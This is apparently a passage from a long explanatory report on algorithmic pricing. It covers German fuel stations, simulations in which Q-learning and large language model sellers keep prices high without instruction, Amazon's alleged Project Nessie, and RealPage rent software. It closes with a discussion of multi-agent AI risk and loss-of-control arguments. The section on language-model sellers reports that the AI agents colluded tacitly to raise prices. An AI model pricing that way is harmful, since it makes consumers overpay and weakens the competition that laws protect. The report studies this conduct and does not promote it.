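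## Pricing software at German fuel stations and on Amazon

Pricing software appears to have raised fuel prices in some German towns after 2017. Nobody has found an agreement between the stations that used it, and the programs may have learned that cutting prices is unprofitable. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, alleges that Amazon used an algorithm designed to take advantage of other companies' software and get rival online shops to raise their prices.

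### How prices can rise without an agreement

Shops that agree on a price usually break the law. But two shops, like two trading agents, can keep prices high without agreeing if each expects the other to match a price cut. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing algorithms hold prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people.

How much a fuel station gains by cutting its price depends largely on how quickly rivals respond. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at 10 cents above cost, so each earns €50 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, sells 800 litres an hour and earns €72. Once the other station matches the cut, they share the customers equally again and earn €45 an hour each. If the rival takes 12 hours to respond, the first station gains €264 and then takes more than two days to lose it at the lower price. If the rival's software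 responds in three minutes, the first station gains €1.10 and loses it within a quarter of an hour.

In general, if a cut earns g more per hour for T hours and then costs c per hour for H hours, it pays only if

g × T > c × H.

Faster software makes T smaller, so there is less reason to cut prices. Each station can work this out without speaking to the other.

Pricing software can also lower prices. Miklós-Thal and Tucker found that better demand forecasts sometimes give firms new reasons to undercut each other. But Brown and MacKay showed that prices can rise when firms compete through algorithms, even without collusion. Theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether pricing software will raise prices in a particular market.

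### Simulated sellers that learned to punish price cuts

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists published a simulation that tested whether programs could learn to collude without any instruction to do so. Their sellers used Q-learning, an old and simple form of AI. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation, where the situation might be the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

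new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + d × best estimate for the next situation).

Here a sets how fast the program learns, and d sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The last term makes collusion possible, because if a price cut earns a lot today but leads the rival to charge little too, the program's estimate for that cut will eventually fall.

Given enough time to learn, the simulated sellers kept prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other lowered its price too, and this punishment faded over several rounds.

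Calvano and his co-authors measured collusion by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

It is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under normal competition and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of both shops could. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reused the same simulated market, and their description of it is enough to work out an example. Each unit costs $1 to supply, and both sellers charge the same price:

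| | Price | Units each seller sells | Profit for each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.47 | 47.1 | $22.3 |
| Partial collusion | $1.70 | 43.5 | $30.4 |
| Monopoly | $1.92 | 36.5 | $33.7 |

At $1.70, the profit gain is (30.4 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or about 71%, even though the price is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Near the monopoly price, sellers who raise prices further lose almost as much from lower sales as they gain from the higher price, so a moderate price rise can earn them most of the extra profit.

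The simulation showed that learning programs could collude, but it was less clear that real shops would use them. The programs take a long time to train, lose the shop money while they try out bad prices, and are easy for competitors to exploit.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models avoid both problems because they are already trained and can work in many settings. Fish and colleagues put two of them in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds at a time. After each round, each model received both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The models could not communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was also a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest collusion.

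The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms use different pricing agents.

Small changes to the model's instructions had a large effect on prices. One version told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while the other reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Over 21 runs with each version, the first led to much higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, the models given the first version also answered correctly that lower prices bring more sales.

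One possible reason is that the models were trying to avoid price wars. Some wrote in their notes that they should do so, and this was more common with the version that led to higher prices. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset their simulations to earlier rounds, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model choose again. It then set substantially higher prices. However, only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars, so concern about them can raise prices but probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

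*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a different kind of market, where sellers choose how much of several products to supply. It found that language models divided the products among themselves, which would leave shoppers facing something closer to a monopoly for each product.

These experiments leave out much of what happens in a real market, where a new shop can open and undercut both sellers, customers can complain, or a manager can step in. But companies are starting to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba, as early users, though not as evidence of collusion.

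Regulators would find it hard to prevent this kind of collusion by checking instructions, because both versions used in the experiment look harmless. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," warning companies that they are still responsible for their software.

### How researchers identified German stations with pricing software

German fuel stations offer a test with real customers. Their prices are public, so researchers and competitors' computers have detailed records for every station in the country. In 2017, the Danish company a2i Systems began offering German stations software that sets prices using past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather. Software developers say most of their customers let such programs run without human intervention.

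In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened to the stations' margins, the gap between pump and wholesale prices. They had no list of stations that used the software. As they explained in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), firms rarely disclose this.

They therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe four signs in a summary of the research:

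- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors' price changes
- how its prices responded to crude oil prices
- how its prices responded to local weather

Suppose a station changes its price about five times a day until June 2017 and about nine times a day afterwards. To find the date of the change, a statistical test compares, for each week, how well the data fit one steady pattern with how well they fit two patterns, one before that week and one after. The week where two patterns fit best is the most likely date. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four signs changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

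Comparing these stations with the rest would still be misleading, because stations choose whether to adopt the software. A manager might buy it because a new competitor has opened across the road and margins are falling. Adopters would then have low margins for a reason unrelated to the software.

To get around this, the researchers used the decisions of brands' head offices as an instrument, since these should affect a station's margin only by changing whether the station adopts the software. A head office may pay part of the cost or train staff, as some did when stations introduced electronic payments. Its decision depends on the whole brand, so it shouldn't reflect a new competitor near one station. The researchers couldn't observe these decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software instead.

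### When margins rose

Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15%. The effect depended on who else was nearby:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, of which only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

The margin increase at stations with competitors probably came from weaker competition rather than from better predictions of demand. Better predictions, which might lead a station to charge more on the evening before a holiday, would also have helped stations with no competitors, but the first row shows that their margins did not rise. The second row suggests that one program facing a human manager was not enough to weaken competition.

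Fuel stations earn little per litre. Figures in an earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) imply an average margin of about 8 cents, so an increase of almost 40% would add only about 3 cents a litre, or €1.50 to a 50-litre tank.

In towns where every station adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow an increase, as expected from the example of the two stations. The 2020 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software, which would fit programs that need time to learn.

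### Doubts about the adopters

These results depend on whether the researchers correctly identified the stations that adopted pricing software. The 2020 draft used three signs of adoption instead of four and allowed eight weeks between them, which classified about 30% of stations as adopters. In both versions, margins rose only where stations had competitors, so that pattern does not seem to depend on the exact definition of adoption. The size of the effect is less certain, because the draft's estimate was about five times as large when the researchers used local broadband quality as the instrument.

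Random mistakes in identifying adopters would mostly make the two groups more alike, and so hide an effect. A more worrying mistake is that a manager who competes with a fast program may start changing prices more often by hand, and the test could then count both stations as adopters. This can't have happened everywhere, because Assad and colleagues found many pairs in which only one station qualified.

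The instrument doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers also built it from these changes in behaviour. If a brand's head office told all its stations to review prices more often and stop starting price wars, but bought no software, many of its stations would show sudden changes in the same month, and their margins might rise. The method would count any rise as an effect of AI. It would also tend to find no increase at stations without competitors, since they had no price wars to stop.

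The faster response to price cuts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Response speed was one of the signs used to identify adopters, so those identified were likely to respond faster anyway. But this doesn't explain why they became faster at following price cuts but not increases.

The timing and the differences between markets still make software the most likely explanation. The study doesn't show whether rival stations used the same vendor's program, which could matter if the vendor pooled their data. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company broke competition rules.

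### Project Nessie

The evidence against Amazon differs in that it comes from the company's internal documents. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023), filed jointly with a group of states, uses them to describe an algorithm, so readers don't have to infer that it existed. But these are allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

Amazon sells some products itself and lets other companies sell theirs on its site. The FTC says that for its own products, Amazon normally matched competitors' prices to the penny, both up and down, and never changed a price first. In the early 2010s it tested changing prices first and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price", because other shops' software was copying Amazon.

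An Amazon algorithm code-named Project Nessie made use of this. For each product, it predicted how likely the cheapest competing shop was to follow a price increase. Where that seemed likely, Amazon raised its price and kept it there if the other shop followed. According to the FTC, Amazon considered the risk worth taking if competitors followed at least 20% of the time.

Suppose Amazon pays $10 for a kettle and sells 100 a day at $15, for a daily profit of $500. It raises the price to $16. If a competing shop stays at $15, Amazon sells only 60 that day, earns $360, which is $140 less than usual, and goes back to $15 the next morning. If the other shop's software copies the increase, Amazon sells 90 a day and earns $540. That is $40 a day more than before, or $560 over two weeks.

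If L is the loss when nobody follows and G the gain when someone does, Amazon breaks even when the chance of being followed is

L / (L + G).

In this example that is 140 / 700, or 20%. The program can make money even if most attempts fail, because a failure lasts a day and a success lasts two weeks. Amazon's revenue from the kettles also falls while its profit rises, and the FTC says both happened in 2015.

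The customer at the other shop now pays $16 as well, because someone once set the shop's software to copy Amazon's price. From then on, Amazon could raise the shop's prices by raising its own, without anyone at the shop speaking to Amazon or deciding that the kettle was worth more.

According to the FTC, in April 2018 customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, for almost $194 million. The FTC also says Amazon calculated that the program brought in over $1 billion of extra profit from 2016 to 2018. That figure excludes whatever people overpaid at other shops.

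### Amazon's reply

Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2023), he said Amazon had used the tool to stop its price matching from making prices "so low that they were unsustainable", and had dropped it several years earlier.

This problem can occur when two shops' programs are each set to charge a cent less than the other. The price of a $15 kettle can then fall to almost nothing without anyone noticing. A program that raises the price and waits for the other shop to follow would fix that. But the FTC says Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit, and in 2017 used it more widely to help fill a $450 million gap in its expected operating profit. Amazon's records of what it earned on these products before each increase should show which account is closer to the truth.

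The FTC also says that Amazon switched Nessie off during the Christmas season and its Prime Day sales, when more journalists and customers were looking at prices. In January 2017, after one such pause, Amazon ran it on twice as many products as before to recover the lost profit. A company only trying to prevent absurdly low prices would have had little reason to do this, although Amazon may have an explanation that the complaint leaves out.

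### Penalties for selling cheaper elsewhere

Nessie is a small part of the case, which mostly concerns companies that sell through Amazon's site. The FTC says that Amazon's software constantly searches the internet for their products. If it finds a lower price elsewhere, Amazon can remove the seller from the "Buy Box", the part of the page where customers click to buy. Almost 98% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box.

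Suppose a company sells a lamp on Amazon for $30, pays $14 in fees and keeps $16. Selling the lamp on its own website costs only $5, so it could charge $21 there and still keep $16. But if Amazon's software finds the lower price, the company may lose most of its Amazon sales, so it charges $30 on its own website too.

With Nessie, other shops could stop copying Amazon's prices and lose little, but a seller that ignores Amazon's penalties may lose much of its business. One seller told the FTC, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

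The FTC and the states estimate that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*). Shoppers have brought a separate case over prices on Walmart's and eBay's sites, and a judge has let part of it go ahead as a class action (Law360, *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*).

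### Where the case stands

US law against price fixing requires an agreement, and the FTC doesn't claim that other shops agreed to anything. It argues instead that Nessie was an "unfair method of competition", which a broader law prohibits. Amazon (2024) replied that no court had ruled in the first instance that conduct was an unfair method of competition even if lawful under the main antitrust statute.

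The judge, John Chun, refused to dismiss the claim. According to the law firm BCLP, he ruled that the FTC had plausibly alleged a violation, which is a much lower standard than proving one. In March 2025 he rejected related claims about Nessie under Pennsylvania's and New Jersey's consumer protection laws (Legal Newsline).

He will decide the rest himself, without a jury, in a trial due to start on 29 March 2027. Both sides answered each other's last major requests on 25 November 2026, and their replies are due on 23 December. The trial date could still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have argued over whether delays to a Californian case against Amazon should push this one back.

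### Whether anything beyond prices changed

The German evidence covers margins and how stations set prices. Drivers who pay €1.50 more for a tank have less to spend on other things, and deliveries may cost slightly more, but any price increase has these effects. Station owners now let software set prices they used to set themselves. They can reverse that decision, though drivers can't, and they have little reason to do so while margins are higher.

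Correction is also difficult because the conduct may be legal. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a station that independently adopts such software breaks no competition law. They suggest that regulators find out which stations use which programs, and test the programs in simulated markets to see whether they punish price cuts. For language models, such tests would have to cover many differently worded instructions.

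If the FTC is right, Amazon did gain some control over other businesses' decisions. Through Nessie, it influenced other shops in the way the ferry company influences the hotelier who copies its price changes. The other shops could have stopped copying Amazon, but they were also earning more on each sale and may not have known why. The penalties gave Amazon power over people in Bales's sense, because they made sellers charge prices they would not otherwise have chosen. The FTC alleges that the penalties also hindered new competitors. A new online shop normally attracts customers by being cheaper, and if sellers dare not charge less there, it may never grow large enough to compete with Amazon.

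However, all of this happened within online retail, and the power went to a company that had designed the software to gain it. The program gained no influence that the company had not intended.

Amazon paused Nessie in 2019. The FTC attributes the pause to pressure from regulators. In January 2022, a senior Amazon executive asked about bringing back "our old friend Nessie". The FTC says Amazon could restart it at any time, and the trial that might prevent this is due to begin more than seven years after the pause.

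## Rent-setting software in US cities

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords used it for about 4.2 million American apartments in 2023, and many of them compete with each other. The most detailed study estimates that coordination through the software added about $25 a month to rents in those apartments. After lawsuits from renters, states and the US Justice Department, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' current private data, but it can still recommend rents in most of the country.

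German fuel stations apparently raised their margins using competitors' public prices. RealPage's clients also gave the company information that their competitors could not otherwise see.

### What the landlords shared

A rental advertisement shows the rent a landlord asks, but not what the tenant agreed to pay or how many people applied. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's program YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, used data from signed leases, rental applications, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage took these data from the software that landlords use to collect rent and manage leases.

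Suppose a manager has ten empty apartments, and the building across the street advertises similar ones for $1,800 a month. If she knows only that price, she might ask for $1,750 to be safe. If private data show that the other building is 97% full and that its last eight tenants all paid $1,800, she can ask for $1,800 too. But the data could instead show that new tenants there get two months free, which lowers the real rent to $1,500 a month. Private data can therefore raise or lower the recommended rent, but either way she has less reason to undercut a competitor just in case.

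RealPage's third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on data that landlords typed in, which sometimes included their competitors' private information. RealPage bought LRO from its own main competitor in 2017.

The Justice Department also objected to the programs' built-in rules. The programs used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation. They would not recommend a rent below the floor, but they could recommend one above the ceiling. Another rule raised the recommended rent once enough apartments of one type had tenants.

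Landlords could reject a recommendation, but it took some effort. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a White House analysis, summarises allegations that users had to give a business reason for each rejection, separately for each floor plan, and that RealPage pressed them to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations. That doesn't prove they felt pressured, since people also accept advice they think is good.

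### Recession, recovery and coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles to identify which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. This evidence is more direct than that in the German fuel study, where researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. By 2019, the 20 largest management companies all used pricing software.

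The researchers compared buildings that used the software with others of similar quality in the same area. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Managers without the software seem to have reacted late to both changes, so the software probably helped some tenants when demand was falling.

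Higher rents in a recovery could come from a faster response to demand or from coordination. The two explanations make different predictions elsewhere:

| | Faster response to demand | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with the software in a recession | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
| Buildings with the software in a boom | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
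| Effect of more neighbours using the same program | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

The recession results support the first explanation. But as more buildings in a neighbourhood adopted the same program, rents in the buildings using it rose and occupancy fell, which a faster response to demand can't explain by itself. Nearby buildings using a different program made no significant difference. Rising costs in some neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers also built a model of how renters in ten cities choose where to live.

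The researchers used the model to calculate what landlords' markups would be if each landlord maximised its own profit and if all users of a program maximised their joint profit. From 2009 to 2017, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted the data significantly better for both YieldStar's users and LRO's. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. Their test of full coordination among all RealPage's users in 2018 and 2019 was inconclusive, perhaps because the company still ran LRO separately.

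In slides about the study, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) describe it as "not forensic evidence of collusion". They had no access to the programs and can't tell why rents looked coordinated. RealPage could have programmed the software to maximize landlords' joint profit, but a statistical mistake might have had the same effect. Rents are usually highest when many people want apartments, so buildings can be full even at high rents. A program that doesn't account for this will greatly underestimate how much tenants respond to price. It would then recommend rents that are too high to all its users, even if nobody intended it to.

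Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that sharing information can also change rents without coordination. A manager who asks for $1,800 after learning that the building across the street is full may still be pursuing only her own profit.

### RealPage's defence

RealPage denies wrongdoing. In an FAQ that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, the company says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents, and that it used anonymised data to estimate how sensitive renters are to price. It also says landlords may follow, change or ignore its recommendations.

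The economist Joseph Harrington gives a reason to doubt that a software company would want to coordinate its clients' rents. A landlord choosing between two programs should prefer the one that earns it more money, and a program that recommends excessive rents will leave it with empty apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated rents become more profitable as more landlords join, which could help a company keep its clients.

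The Justice Department's case relies partly on RealPage's private statements. The department says one executive told others there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that held the industry back. This suggests that RealPage saw less competition as a benefit of its product, though it doesn't show how the program calculated rents.

### What it cost a household

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019, coordination added $24.90 a month (about $300 a year) to the average rent in apartments that used the software. The increase would have been $53 a month (about $640 a year) if RealPage had fully merged its two groups of users.

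A rough calculation shows why the effect isn't larger. In their model, when a building raises its rent and 100 households leave, about 79 move to rentals outside the data, such as smaller buildings, and 21 move to another large apartment building. If a fifth of those large buildings use the same program, about four of the 100 households end up with another of its users. A landlord who cares only about its own profit loses all 100, but landlords who coordinate get about four back between them. The extra markup is therefore roughly

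share of leavers who stay within the group × profit per apartment.

In the model, a typical building loses about 3.26% of its tenants when it raises the rent by 1%. Its landlord earns the most when profit is 1/3.26 of the rent, or about 31%. On a rent of $1,750, that is $537 a month, and 4.2% of that is about $23, which is close to the full estimate.

Apartment buildings are also usually almost full, so they can't take in many households that leave other buildings. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol use this to explain why landlords would gain little from coordinating, according to PYMNTS.

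The Council of Economic Advisers reached a much higher figure for 2023, $70 a month or 4% of rent. That is $840 a year for one household and $3.8 billion for all of them. Its method, which the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) describes, used two numbers from an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim. A single building that raised its rent by 1% would lose 4.79% of its tenants, but all large apartment buildings raising rents together would lose only 1.93%. The Council assumed that a program's users move from the first number to the second in a straight line as the program's market share grows:

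tenants lost per 1% rise = 4.79 − share × (4.79 − 1.93).

With a share of 20%, the result is 4.22, so the profit-maximising markup is 1/4.22, or 23.7% of the rent, compared with 20.9% for a landlord acting alone. For an apartment that rents for $1,750, the difference is about $63 a month.

This shortcut probably overstates the cost. The latest version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper changes the two numbers to 3.26 and 1.30. Putting those into the Council's formula raises the $63 to about $106, but the full model that produced them gives only $25. The two estimates use rents from different years, but rents didn't change nearly enough to explain a fourfold gap.

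When landlords who use the software charge more, others nearby can raise their rents too. Neither estimate includes those increases, so the Council called its total a lower bound, and Calder-Wang and Kim say theirs is probably one as well. Their estimate of $25 a month across 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly total.

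### Did it cause evictions?

An extra $300 a year could matter a great deal to a family already struggling to pay rent. But neither study shows whether the software caused evictions or homelessness, because Calder-Wang and Kim measured rents and occupancy, and the Council measured only rents. Occupancy fell where more buildings used the same program, which suggests that some households lived elsewhere. They may have found a cheaper apartment nearby, moved in with relatives or become homeless.

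To isolate the software's effect, researchers could compare eviction filings in similar neighbourhoods before and after nearby buildings adopted it. They would have to separate a rent increase of perhaps 1% to 4% from everything else that makes housing expensive. The Council says the root cause of high housing costs is a shortage of homes.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022 and early 2023 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025.

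In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. For each building, RealPage may use that owner's private data and public information, but generally not private data from competitors. The settlement also changes how RealPage may train its models and design its software:

- Private data used for training must be at least 12 months old and can't come from current leases.
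- RealPage's current models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state.
- RealPage can't survey landlords for private data or host discussions of pricing strategy.
- Landlords choose their own settings for accepting recommendations automatically, and RealPage can't reward them for accepting.
- If recommendations can go above the ceiling, they must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage.

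One of the exceptions lets a new building without two years of records use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A court must approve it, but RealPage agreed to follow it in the meantime.

The settlement includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reported that Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, called the settlement "as good as any relief we would get". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said it gave algorithmic price-fixing "a green light". The company's lawyer said the department had agreed to "bless the legality" of RealPage's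 product changes, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the settlement would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules for competing landlords. The worry is reasonable because landlords who follow the same rules may set similar rents even if each uses only its own data. After reading eight public comments, the Justice Department still supported the settlement.

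Landlords have settled too. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, reached a deal with the Justice Department in August 2025, and Willow Bridge did so in July 2026. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay penalties to nine states, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

In the renters' case, a judge gave final approval in October 2026 to settlements worth about $360 million with dozens of landlords, who deny wrongdoing. The settlements cover people who rented apartments where the landlord had a licence for RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. If about 4.2 million apartments qualify, the settlements come to roughly $86 per apartment for seven years,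 before any legal fees. If rent was $25 a month higher, the extra rent over that time would be about $2,100 per apartment.

The landlords are therefore paying back about 4% of what they may have gained. US law lets people harmed by price fixing claim three times their losses, so the landlords could have owed far more if they had lost at trial. The renters' lawyers may have accepted the low figure because they saw a serious risk of losing.

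### New laws in 2025 and 2026

San Francisco and Philadelphia restricted rent-setting software in 2024. In 2025, New York became the first state to ban it, with a law that took effect on 15 December. The law stops landlords from pooling rental data to set rents, whether or not the data are private, according to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*. It therefore goes further than the federal settlement.

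California's Assembly Bill 325, also passed in 2025, applies to every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices, but does not ban the software itself.

RealPage sued to block New York's law, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that its recommendations are advice and that banning advice violates the constitutional right to free speech. In January 2026, New York asked the court to dismiss the case, and RealPage opposed the request in February (Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*). If RealPage wins, other states may have to regulate how landlords use recommendations instead of banning the recommendations themselves.

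More governments have acted since. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed a law on 23 July 2026 regulating landlords' use of rent-setting software (WHYY's *New Jersey takes aim at rent-setting algorithms used by landlords*). That month, a Philadelphia tenant sued Willow Bridge in what may be the first case under the city's law. In November, the Los Angeles City Council voted unanimously to have its housing staff recommend rules (MyNewsLA's *LA City Looks to Regulate Rent-Setting Technology* (2026)).

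Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that these laws are vague and differ from place to place, so companies can't be sure what is legal. Broad bans also harm tenants if the software lowers rents in recessions. A landlord in New York who can't use pooled data may take longer to notice that demand has fallen, and tenants may pay too much in the meantime.

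### Confined or only changed?

The federal settlement restricts the use of competitors' current private data to recommend rents. It still allows a single company to advise many competing landlords and to train its models on their older data.

Whether the settlement lowers rents depends on what caused the coordination. If RealPage's programs used current private data to coordinate rents, the settlement should help a good deal. If they instead underestimated how much tenants care about price, they could make the same mistake with year-old data. Calder-Wang and Kim's results for LRO are a reason for concern, because LRO needed less private data than YieldStar, yet its users' rents also looked coordinated. Their data end in 2019, so they don't cover rents under the new rules.

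New York's ban should do more to stop coordination through shared data, if it survives in court. But landlords could still use separate programs that react to advertised rents, and the evidence from German fuel stations suggests that this may be enough to weaken competition. Rents change less often than fuel prices and apartments differ more, so it might be harder for programs to learn to weaken competition in housing.

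RealPage gained some influence over decisions that separate landlords used to make. The standard index of market concentration runs from near 0 for many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Ownership of large apartment buildings scored below 80 in each of the ten cities Calder-Wang and Kim modelled. When the buildings are grouped by pricing software instead of by owner, Seattle scores almost 3,000, well above 1,800, the level above which the Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated. Landlords could cancel their subscriptions, but about 96.5% of RealPage's customers renewed in 2019.

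This influence stayed within rental housing. Tenants had less money for other things, but RealPage did not decide how they spent it. The dispute reached politics because renters, prosecutors and legislators objected, and RealPage has so far failed to stop several governments from restricting its product. The response was slow, since about 15% of apartments already used pricing software in 2011, more than a decade before the first of these lawsuits.

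## What these cases can show about misaligned AI

RealPage's programs could only recommend rents. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, might set prices one day and look for flaws in a server the next. Some writers on AI risk nevertheless use trading programs and recommender systems as early examples of what such agents could do. How useful these examples are depends on which part of the argument the writers want to support.

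### The 2010 crash as a precedent

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three kinds of failure that can occur when many AI agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They use the Flash Crash as an example of destabilising dynamics, one of seven conditions that can lead to such failures, and don't list it under any of the three kinds.

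Hammond and colleagues say the trading programs entered a feedback loop, in which each program's trades changed the conditions the others were responding to. They say high-frequency trading contributed to the crash, but accept that it did not cause it. Arms races and ecological disasters can also involve feedback loops, but Hammond and colleagues think flash crashes stand out because of their speed. Firms compete to have the fastest software, which leaves people less time to step in when something goes wrong.

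They suggest that regulators could also apply the remedy to AI, for example by forcing a pause when a group of AI agents starts to behave abnormally. The sterling crash of 2016 is a reason for caution, because a pause on one exchange may have made the fall worse while trading continued elsewhere. A pause would probably have to cover most of the agents involved.

All of this concerns fast software inside one domain, and the evidence from 2010 supports it fairly well. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) makes the larger claim that the crash is a precedent for gradual loss of control over AI. Chin points out that markets took years to hand trading over to software and then collapsed within minutes.

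Chin grants that nobody lost their life or their autonomy in the crash, so little of the comparison holds. In Chin's model of gradual loss of control, AI replaces workers, people can no longer afford what they need, and they lose their autonomy. None of those steps happened in 2010. Chin also rates the reach of this risk as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, so even on Chin's account the crash is not an example of harm spreading to outsiders. For sudden loss of control, Chin's precedent is the 1973 military coup in Chile, after which the army ruled for 17 years. The coup did not involve software, so neither it nor the crash is an example of software causing a loss of control.

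### Recommender systems as evidence about culture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that culture is the most dangerous route by which AI could disempower people, because culture shapes what they want. A slow change in values is harder to notice than the loss of a job to AI, because people may feel only that they have changed their minds, and so they may never object.

Sahoo says this is not speculative, because recommendation algorithms have already demonstrated that they can radicalise political discourse, shift election results and erode trust in institutions across whole societies. The only source cited for this dates from 2014, before Facebook's 2018 ranking change, the experiments on X and the Romanian election. The later evidence is weaker than Sahoo's claim:

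- Political parties told Facebook that its ranking had made them more negative, but the experiments could not test whether this was true.
- Nobody has measured how many votes a recommender system moved, even in Romania. X's feed shifted some opinions slightly and had no detectable effect on party loyalty.
- In Romania, one election expert thinks trust in elections suffered, but he blames the court's decision to annul the vote.

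Sahoo's argument about unnoticed change is better than the example. The people who switched to X's algorithmic feed probably thought of their new opinions as their own. Researchers can still detect a change that people don't notice in themselves by comparing them with a randomly chosen group that kept the old feed. This doesn't work when everyone is affected at once, as with the parties that adapted to Facebook's ranking, so a slow change that reached everybody could be very hard to find.

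Even strong evidence about feeds would address only part of Sahoo's worry. Sahoo accepts that recommendation algorithms shape human culture without replacing the people who make it. Newer AI could also write stories itself and act as a friend, teacher or therapist, and the studies of feeds did not test AI in these roles.

### Simple programs and capable agents

The programs in the nine cases had narrow aims and did not plan. Waddell & Reed's program sold 75,000 contracts and stopped, and it could not have pursued any other goal. A common reply is that if software this simple can disturb things outside its own market, more capable software should be able to do more.

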